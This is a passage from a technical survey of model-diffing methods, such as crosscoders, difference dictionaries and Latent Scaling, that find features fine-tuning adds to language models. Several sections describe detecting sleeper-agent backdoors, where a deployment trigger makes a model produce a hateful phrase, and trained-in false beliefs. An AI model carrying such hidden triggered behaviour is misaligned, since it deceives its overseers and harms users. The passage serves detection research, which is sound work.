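Between D and F, only the model changes. A latent that has only adapted to the new data should already have moved between S and D, so it should move little in this step. From M to F only the data changes, so a latent affected by a general change in the model should also move little, having already moved between S and M. A latent that rotates in both final steps may therefore reflect something that the new model does specifically with the new data. Bricken and colleagues looked at latents with both cosines below 0.7, or rotations of more than about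 46°, so the 40° rotation of A would not qualify.

The main test used sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated a hateful phrase whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 rotated past the threshold in both steps. One of the most strongly rotated responded to text in which the model wrote that it was in deployment. Turning this latent up made the model produce the phrase without the tag. Turning off this latent alone didn't prevent the behaviour, but turning off a group of latents with similar directions did.

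Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection with the trigger. Claude, the language model that Bricken and colleagues used to check the latents, flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a control experiment, they kept the data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents. The two-path design therefore doesn't completely remove the effect of the data, and a high share of relevant-looking latents doesn't show that the model has learned anything. However, the control latents differed in that they mostly responded to single words from the phrase, rotated less, and never produced the behaviour when turned up. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and that researchers should check its candidates by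 intervening on them.

A small-scale replication used a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Of the active latents that rotated in both steps, 71% responded to the trigger or the phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This isn't directly comparable with the original 12%, because the replication used an automatic rule to judge relevance and put the trigger in half of the examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues put sleeper-agent data in 1% of theirs. The two paths end with different dictionaries, and in the replication the same latent sometimes responded to different words in each.

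The number of latents is fixed, so the dictionary can represent a new feature only by redirecting an existing latent. A low cosine can therefore mean either that an old feature has rotated or that its latent now represents something else. Comparing the inputs that activate the latent before and after training can help distinguish these cases. If the whole layer rotates, though, many latents will have low cosines even if nothing important has changed.

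Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, applied the approach to LLaVA-MORE, which answers questions about images and is built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They took published dictionaries for the language model and fine-tuned them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. In the early layers, dictionaries trained on image activations rotated so much that latents became hard to match, so the researchers used dictionaries trained only on the text positions.

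They followed one path instead of two, so they could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data. They called a latent adapted if it was active on visual input and its cosine was in the lowest quarter, which was true of about 5% of latents. But a quarter of latents will always fall in the lowest quarter, however little the model has changed. The 5% is therefore useful for choosing which latents to study, but it does not estimate how much fine-tuning changed the model. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, applied the same criteria to three families of models and obtained about 5%, 20% and 13%, out of a possible 25%. They also matched latents across the full dictionaries to check that each was still the same feature after fine-tuning.

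### Training one dictionary on both models

For each input, the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, takes in the old model's activation h and the new model's activation h′. Two encoders, E and E′, contribute to a single code:

z = ReLU(Eh + E′h′ + b)

Separate decoders then rebuild the two activations from this code:

ĥ = Wz + c and ĥ′ = W′z + c′

Each latent therefore has one level of activity but two decoder vectors, w for the old model and w′ for the new one. Training adjusts both encoders and both decoders to minimise

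‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ[z₁(‖w₁‖ + ‖w′₁‖) + … + zₘ(‖wₘ‖ + ‖w′ₘ‖)]

The first two terms penalise reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activity by the combined length of its two vectors. The penalty includes the lengths because a crosscoder, unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, can't fix them at one. They have to vary because each vector's length shows how much the latent contributes to the corresponding model.

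If only the new model encodes a feature, the latent's old vector doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The penalty uses the sum of the two vectors' lengths. If the new vector has length 1 and the old one has length 0.1, removing the old one lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead treated the two as one long vector, the combined length would fall only from 1.005 to 1, so there would be much less pressure to remove the old one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), report that only the sum produces latents exclusive to one model.

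Researchers label a latent by its relative norm difference:

Δ = ½(1 + (‖w′‖ − ‖w‖) / max(‖w′‖, ‖w‖))

A latent with a score of 0 contributes only to the old model, and one with a score of 1 contributes only to the new model. At 0.5, the latent's vectors for the two models are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with its chatbot version. They labelled latents scoring 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only.

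As an example, take a latent with w = (0.06, 0.08, 0) and w′ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose lengths are 0.1 and 1. If its activity on some input is 2, it adds (0.12, 0.16, 0) to the old reconstruction and (0, 1.2, 1.6) to the new one, at a cost of 2 × 1.1λ = 2.2λ. Its relative norm difference is

½(1 + (1 − 0.1)/1) = 0.95

which makes it chat-only, even though its old vector isn't exactly zero. In general, a latent is chat-only if its old vector is at most a fifth as long as its new one. If the old vector were half as long, the score would be 0.75 and the latent would have no label. The score is also sensitive to the overall size of the activations. If every activation in the new model became 30% longer, a feature that had not otherwise changed would score about 0.62, just outside the shared range. Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind, because their chat model had larger activations.

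The score doesn't measure direction, so researchers also calculate the cosine between w and w′. Suppose A rotates from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) but remains active on the same inputs. A single latent can represent it with one vector in each model, giving a score of 0.5 and a cosine of 0. The crosscoder has then identified an old feature that moved. B, which faded to half its length, would have a score of 0.25 and a cosine of 1. N, a new feature, would have a score of 1.

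Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups by relative norm. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, less than half a percent of the total, and the rest were mostly shared. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarity. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways, but they did not test this.

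Features can be placed in the wrong one of these three groups. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make an old feature appear chat-only, and that a different sparsity rule greatly reduces this problem. A near-zero old vector therefore means only that the crosscoder didn't use that latent to reconstruct the old model, which may still have had the feature.

### Training on the difference

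A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything the two models encode, so it devotes most of its latents to what they have in common. A difference dictionary instead learns to reconstruct only the change in activation, h′ − h. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the equations for both designs. In SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 960 numbers in each activation, its crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers and its difference dictionary takes in 960. The code for the difference dictionary is

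z = ReLU(E(h′ − h) + b)

and the decoder rebuilds the difference from z. Anything that both models encode identically cancels before training starts.

If training only adds N, the difference is N itself, and the dictionary can learn it directly. But changing an old feature also produces a difference. If B fades to half its length, the difference is a vector of length 0.5 pointing in the opposite direction to B. If A rotates 40° towards N, the difference is a vector of length 0.68, at an angle of 110° to A. This vector looks quite unlike A, although the pattern in the input is the same. A difference dictionary therefore finds changes but does not show whether they involve old or new features. To interpret a latent, researchers would have to check whether anything in the old model responded to the same inputs.

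The approach is especially attractive when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that standard crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to find the subtle shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a modified crosscoder for these cases.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Subtracting activations makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates. A crosscoder does not need this, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the models' activations can also differ in length. Lindsey and colleagues had already trained a crosscoder on three models of increasing size. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers. They first had to align the text, because the models split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) differently.

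Standard crosscoders favour shared latents because a single shared latent can reduce reconstruction error in both models. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance into three parts, one for each model and one for both. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones, and the loss still adds the two models' reconstruction errors.

In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 100 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no real concept. Researchers also choose the number of exclusive latents, so that number can't be used to estimate how much two models differ.

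To check latents from real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's vector. They added the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's, then had a language model rate how similar the effects were. If the effects differed, the latent was more likely to be exclusive to one model. Latents in the dedicated parts scored better on this test than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. One latent from the dedicated parts, found in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, controlled whether Qwen gave answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

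Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a way to screen new models for unexpected behaviour, but says only a small fraction of the thousands of latents it flags may matter. It also says the method does not determine where a difference came from. If the two models don't share a starting point, a latent exclusive to one of them can't be described as added or lost during training.

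Jiralerspong and Bricken also use a different score, the length of one model's vector divided by the sum of both vectors' lengths. For the latent with lengths 0.1 and 1, this gives 0.91 instead of 0.95. The two scores agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, so a cut-off chosen for one doesn't apply to the other.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Models it can compare | What happens if a feature rotates | More than two checkpoints |
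|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen old dictionary | versions of one model | its latent seems to fade | yes, by reusing the dictionary |
| Stage-wise diffing | versions of one model | its latent can rotate with it | not in the original design |
| Difference dictionary | versions of one model | the change appears in another direction | only in pairs |
| Crosscoder | any models, if their inputs can be aligned | one latent can have a different vector in each model | yes, with a decoder for each |

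For a long sequence of tasks, the frozen dictionary takes the least compute, but it gets less reliable as features move away from their original directions. Fine-tuning the dictionary at each checkpoint lets it follow these changes. Barez and colleagues describe a method, SAE-Track, that does this by starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. Small changes in a latent's meaning could still accumulate over many checkpoints until it represents something quite different.

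A crosscoder can include all the checkpoints at once. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one code for several models and scores each latent by each model's share of the total decoder length. With three checkpoints, a latent that is equally strong throughout would have shares of one third each. A latent that appeared during the second stage of training and then stayed would have shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But adding a checkpoint later requires more training, because the crosscoder has to be trained on all of them at once.

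The amount of fine-tuning also affects the choice between crosscoders and stage-wise diffing. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, a crosscoder found the latents related to the sleeper agent but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing did better. Lindsey and colleagues expect crosscoders to be more useful when fine-tuning is extensive compared with pretraining, because the new model is then more likely to have abstractions that the old dictionary can't express.

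## When is an apparently new feature an artefact of the comparison?

A crosscoder can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models encode, so such a latent may not be a feature that fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can cause this. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the base vector of a concept that is weaker in the base model.

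### Latent decoupling

Suppose that both models encode a concept with a vector of length 1, and that the concept is active at strength 1 on the same inputs in each. A single shared latent can represent it, with a penalty (leaving out λ) of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 whenever the concept is present. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent with vectors of length 1 and 0, and a chat-only latent with vectors of length 0 and 1. Both would be active on the same inputs, and their total penalty would be 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

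Splitting the concept can even be an advantage if the models use it on slightly different inputs. Suppose it is active in both models on 100 inputs, in the base model alone on another 20, and in the chat model alone on another 20. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each group, with a total sparsity penalty of 100 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 240. Two single-model latents, each active on 120 inputs, have the same total penalty and leave a dictionary entry free for something else. But the concept would be inactive in the base model on only 20 of the 120 inputs where the "chat-only" latent is active.

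### Complete shrinkage

A small calculation shows how the penalty can delete a vector. Suppose that a latent has an activity of 1 and represents a concept of strength s in the base model. If its base vector points in the right direction and has length b, the part of the loss that depends on b is

(s − b)² + λb

The slope of this expression is zero at b = s − λ/2. Since a length can't be negative, the best b is zero whenever s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 gets a vector of length 0.75. A concept of strength 0.2 gets no vector, because a vector of length 0.2 would reduce the squared error by only 0.04 while adding 0.1 to the penalty.

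If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its relative norm difference is therefore 1, and the base model seems to lack it. The true strengths would give 0.9, on the border of the chat-only range. Partial shrinkage also distorts the score. A concept with strength 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model gets vectors of length 0.15 and 0.75, which give a score of 0.9. Its true strengths would give 0.8, too low for the chat-only label. At this value of λ, a concept can be up to 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model and still count as chat-only.

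### Latent Scaling

Both failures leave traces in the base model's activations, and Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to find them. It measures how much of a latent's chat vector is present in the base model's activations when the latent is active. Let z(x) be the latent's activity on input x, w′ its chat vector, and y(x) the activations to be explained. The test finds the number β that minimises the sum over all inputs of

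‖βz(x)w′ − y(x)‖²

Expanding the square gives a term in β², a term in β and a constant. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

β = Σ z(x) (w′·y(x)) / (‖w′‖² Σ z(x)²)

In a simple case, w′ has length 1, the latent takes the value 0 or 1, and the activations contain the concept either at strength α or not at all. Then β is α times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the concept is present.

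Minder and colleagues divide β for the base activations by β for the chat activations. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. The base value is rarely exactly zero, because in superposition even a new vector overlaps with old ones. Dividing by the chat value shows how large the overlap is relative to that value.

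To find the cause of a high ratio, they apply the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses. The reconstruction ratio uses the two reconstructions, ĥ and ĥ′, in place of the activations. It is high after decoupling, because other latents contribute the concept to the base reconstruction. The error ratio uses each activation minus the contributions of all the other latents. It is high after shrinkage, because no latent accounts for the concept in the base model. The next table gives both ratios for the examples above, ignoring shrinkage in the decoupled case.

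| Concept | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| strength 0.2 in the base model, with its vector shrunk to zero | 0.2 | 0 |
| decoupled, with 100 of the chat-only latent's 120 inputs in common | 0 | 0.83 |
| equally strong in both models, with one shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues classify a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. These cut-offs are conventions, and the shrunken concept in the table lies exactly on one of them.

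The test can also miss an old feature, because it measures the concept only along the chat vector. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a feature by 90° and the crosscoder splits it into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. The L1 penalty allows this because it depends on the vectors' lengths, not their directions. The chat vector is then perpendicular to the base vector, so both ratios are zero and the test classifies the old feature as chat-specific.

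### Why BatchTopK helps

BatchTopK sparsity limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength. For each batch of n inputs, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's activity on each input by the combined length of that latent's two vectors. It keeps the activities with the nk largest products and sets the rest to zero. An input can have more or fewer than k active latents, as long as the average is k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection.

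Without the λb term, the best length for a base vector is the concept's actual strength, so a concept of strength 0.2 keeps a vector of length 0.2. Splitting a concept also becomes inefficient. In the example with 100 common inputs, the accurate description with three latents uses 140 activations, one for each input, while the description with two latents uses 240. The crosscoder can use the 100 activations saved to reconstruct other concepts, although the third latent takes up a place in its dictionary.

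BatchTopK is still biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces the loss by 1 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the most active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their tests did not increase. The bias therefore helps prevent false discoveries, but it may also exclude some real chat-only latents.

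### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and its chat version. The activations came from layer 13 of 26 as the models processed a mixture of web pages and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 134. Most of the difference came from artefacts. In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the two groups didn't overlap, and the chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero.

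The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often active together, as expected under decoupling. But about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and a few were almost never active together. Those few suggest that both models encode a concept in the same direction but use it on different inputs.

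The same comparison on other models gave similar results. The table counts a latent as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: new-model-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: new-model-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
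| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

In the last two comparisons, the BatchTopK crosscoder made no false discoveries because it labelled no latents as exclusive to the new model. This narrower training may have added almost nothing, or the crosscoder may have missed what it added. The label did miss latents in the Gemma chat comparison, where 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2 but only 134 were chat-only by length. At least 167 latents that were nearly absent from the base model's activations therefore didn't get the label.

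### Patching latents into the base model

Latent Scaling measures activations, so it can't show whether a latent affects what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching, which means replacing part of one model's activations with values from another. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen group of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. The baseline was the divergence with unmodified base activations, and adding a useful group of latents should greatly reduce it.

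On 512 conversations, the gap was more than three times as large for the first nine tokens they measured as for whole responses. They left out the first token of each response. Patching in all the latents closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens and 59% over whole responses, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders.

Minder and colleagues then ranked latents by relative norm difference, using all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half only 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling identified a group that worked nearly as well as BatchTopK's best half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found some of the relevant latents, but relative norm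 difference didn't distinguish them from the artefacts.

This is good evidence for the BatchTopK ranking, because the researchers calculated the ranking without using the models' predictions. It is weaker evidence about the chat-only label, since only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents had that label.

The crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that, over whole responses, patching in the chat model's reconstruction or its reconstruction error each closed about 60% of the gap, with the error working slightly better. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the two effects must overlap. A complete list of a crosscoder's chat-specific latents could still leave out much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

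### What the surviving latents respond to

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One had an activation of 48 when a user wrote that the Eiffel Tower was in Texas, but did not activate when the user wrote that it was in Paris. Another activated strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?" Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were the hardest to interpret.

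About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap at least as well as the better half of the latents had. Much of the difference between the models therefore appears at a few positions in each conversation.

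The number of new latents therefore depends on how researchers format the text. An independent L1 crosscoder, trained on the same layer of the same two models but without the chat template, had only 265 chat-only latents. It was also smaller, with 16,384 latents in total, and Minder and colleagues suggest that both the missing template and the smaller size contributed to the low count.

Even the latents that pass every test may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing one that has started to respond to different inputs. For example, suppose the base model has a direction for refusals that is active on refusals in stories, and fine-tuning makes it active on harmful requests, before the model has written anything. A latent for this new use would be active only on harmful requests, where the direction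 is inactive in the base model, so both of its ratios would be zero even though the direction is old. To detect this, researchers would have to look for the direction in the base model's activations on other kinds of text, as the pairs of similar latents with different contexts suggest.

Minder and colleagues also tested only the middle layers of fairly small models and paid little attention to shared and base-only latents, where rotated and lost features could appear.

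### Changing the crosscoder's objective

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed a different problem with latents exclusive to one model. In their comparisons, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The only new thing about such a latent could be that the crosscoder had combined several concepts in it.

They reproduced the pattern with artificial activations made from known features. When a crosscoder with 4,096 latents had to represent 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When one with 1,024 latents had to represent 700, the exclusive latents were active more often. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the L1 penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice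 as large. If the dictionary has too few latents, an exclusive latent has to reduce the error more to be included, and it can do so by combining several concepts.

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the objective to ease this competition. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared, forced each of these to have the same vector in both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The lower penalty lets these latents be active often, so they capture much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a sleeper agent with the model it came from, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or to the hateful phrase.

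The other 240,000 latents still have the ordinary L1 penalty, so the new objective doesn't rule out shrinkage or decoupling among them. It also doesn't explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, often responding to similar contexts, when fine-tuning had presumably not removed one feature for each one it added. Their basic simulation didn't reproduce this symmetry, but it appeared when the two simulated models used the same features on partly different inputs, because the crosscoder represented many of those features as exclusive to each model. This is close to Minder and colleagues' account of decoupling, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and say only that differences in use plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry. The Gemma crosscoder was not symmetrical, with 1,437 base-only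 latents and 3,176 chat-only ones.

Dumas and colleagues question whether crosscoders should be the default method. They trained a difference dictionary on the two Gemma models and used Latent Scaling to choose its chat-specific latents. The dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A smaller dictionary with 2,304 latents kept the advantage, closing 82% of the gap.

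Latent Scaling can also help show whether a change found by a difference dictionary involves an old feature. If fine-tuning makes an old feature 30% stronger, the difference is a vector of length 0.3 along the old direction. The scaling ratio is 1/1.3, or 0.77, which correctly identifies the feature as old. But the test can give the wrong answer when a feature rotates. If the feature rotates by an angle θ and keeps a length of 1, the difference vector has a dot product of cos θ − 1 with the old vector and 1 − cos θ with the new one, so the ratio is −1 for any angle. A rule that classes every feature with a ratio below 0.3 as new would include the rotated feature, so a strongly negative ratio is a reason to check for rotation.

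### Delta-Crosscoder and a test with no difference

When fine-tuning is narrow, a comparison is more likely to miss a change than to invent one. A small change adds little to the reconstruction error, so a BatchTopK crosscoder spends most of its active latents on what the models share. The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared and adds a term to the loss:

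‖(h′ − h) − (W′ − W)z‖²

This term sets the shared latents in z to zero, so only the others can explain the change in activations. The researchers also generate responses to 200,000 prompts, half with the old model and half with the fine-tuned one, and pass every text through both models. This emphasises text on which the models differ and doesn't require the fine-tuning data.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a preference for cats. For each model, it examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. A method succeeded if adding or subtracting a latent's vector while the model wrote (steering) affected the trained behaviour, and the inputs that activated the latent most also fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents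 succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four with k = 400 and on either four or five with k = 200, where the paper's counts are inconsistent. The paper calls these failures false positives, but they are misses, because the method failed to find a change that was there.

A method designed to amplify small differences might also find differences that don't exist. To check this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A latent's relative norm is one model's share of the combined vector length, so equal lengths give 0.5. The non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect when used for steering.

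The comparison of identical models shows that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, but it is an easy test. Every concept has the same strength in both copies, so shrinkage would affect both vectors equally and couldn't make a latent exclusive to one copy. A harder control would compare the old model with a version trained a little longer on its original data. The activations would then differ without any new task, and researchers could count the latents that the method wrongly attributed to a new task.

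The successful latents may not be new features either. In one run, the highest relative norm was 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, the old vector was only about 10% shorter than the new one, and Minder and colleagues' cut-offs would class the latent as shared. Steering also worked in models that had not had the narrow training. One of these correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed with the claim when the researchers added the latent's vector. Its later layers could therefore already use that direction. Delta-Crosscoder is better evidence of which directions changed than of which ones fine-tuning created.

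### Variation between dictionaries

A better training objective doesn't make a dictionary unique. Shi and colleagues review several experiments in which a dictionary's latents depended on its size, its training objective or its random starting point. In one, Leask and colleagues added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one that had no close match for them. This reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed real information. If researchers had used the small dictionary for the old model and the large one for the new model, they could have mistaken those latents for newly added features.

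Large dictionaries have problems too. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a dictionary for the language model GPT-2. It explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own latents for each vector, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations of simpler ones. Makelov and colleagues showed that a dictionary can also split features that have no parts. On data they generated from two features, a dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. In Delta-Crosscoder, a dictionary about six times as large found around six related latents where the smaller one had found one or two, although both were used to compare the same models.

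Random starting points mainly affect less important latents. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared in independent training runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents mostly responded to rare details of wording. But the unstable latents from different runs lay in similar subspaces, so the dictionaries seem to have described the same information with different sets of vectors. Comparing subspaces can therefore reveal a match that comparing individual vectors would miss.

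Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung found that one type of dictionary seemed stable only because every run started from the same vectors. With independent starting points, it had no advantage in stability. Stage-wise diffing also gives its dictionaries a common starting point, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the latents match the network's own features.

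An old latent can also fail to respond to an input that contains its feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on a dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and measured how many of these also activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. When people compared 62 of the passages that failed to activate their latent with the originals, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, close to the 83% for passages that succeeded, so differences in the passages don't explain the failures.

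Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short", because a latent for that word also represents its first letter. If the new model's dictionary divides features among its latents differently, a latent can seem to respond to new inputs even though the model's own feature has not changed.

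A convincing description of a latent doesn't establish whether it is a new feature or an artefact of the comparison. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that most activated either single coordinates of a language model's final layer or random directions in it. Participants found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

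### A checklist for claims of a new feature

1. Report the layer, the text (including any chat template), the dictionary's size and the cut-offs, because the number of new latents depends on all of them.
2. Repeat the comparison with several random starting points and dictionary sizes, and compare subspaces as well as single vectors.
3. Run the method on two identical models, and then on two that differ only in how long they trained on the old data.
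4. Measure how strongly the latent's vector is present in the old model's activations. Check both the reconstruction and the error, and don't rely on vector lengths alone.
5. Look for the same direction in the old model on other kinds of text, in case the feature has only changed its use. Then train a probe on the old model's activations for the same inputs, in case the feature has rotated.
6. Test old latents on many examples of the concept before concluding from their silence that the old model lacked it.
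7. Intervene on the latent in both models. An effect in the new model shows that its direction matters there, and a similar effect in the old model suggests that the later layers could already use it.
8. Measure how much of the change in behaviour lies in the reconstruction error, where the dictionary has no latent to describe it.

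## What happens to single features over a sequence of tasks?

Comparing two checkpoints shows the net change in each feature but not how it happened. Over five tasks, a feature might weaken during the second, strengthen during the third and lose its readout during the fourth. To describe such histories, Masip and colleagues worked out how rotation and scaling affect a feature's readability. They then tested their account on an artificial model with known features and on a small image classifier.

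### Allocated capacity

Rotation can make a feature overlap with others, and scaling can make it fade. If the later layers don't adjust, either change also leaves the feature's readout misaligned. Allocated capacity combines overlap and fading in one number. If v₁ to vₙ are a layer's feature vectors, the capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (vᵢ·vᵢ)² / [(vᵢ·v₁)² + (vᵢ·v₂)² + … + (vᵢ·vₙ)²]

The denominator includes the vector's product with itself, so the capacity is 1 if vᵢ is orthogonal to every other vector and lower if it isn't. A vector of length zero has a capacity of 0 by definition. If all the features vary independently and by the same amount, Cᵢ is the share of the variance in a readout along vᵢ that comes from feature i.

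| First vector | Second vector | First capacity | Second capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Rotating the second vector to (0.6, 0.8) makes its dot product with the first 0.6, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.6²) = 0.74. Halving the first vector then reduces its dot product with itself to 0.25 and with the second to 0.3. The first feature's capacity falls to 0.25²/(0.25² + 0.3²) = 0.41, while the second's rises to 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. The last row shows that fading does not reduce a feature's capacity if the vectors are orthogonal.

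A linear readout can recover a feature exactly unless the feature's vector is a linear combination of the others, which is common when a layer has more features than dimensions. Masip and colleagues set a stricter condition. According to them, a new readout can repair misalignment but cannot restore lost capacity, because a perfect linear readout requires a feature vector orthogonal to all the others. However, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are not orthogonal, and the readout (1, −0.75) still returns 1 for the first feature and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. If the first vector halves, the readout (2, −1.5) gives the same results, although this longer readout also doubles any noise in the layer. A feature with low capacity is therefore harder to read but may still be recoverable.

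### The feature-reader model

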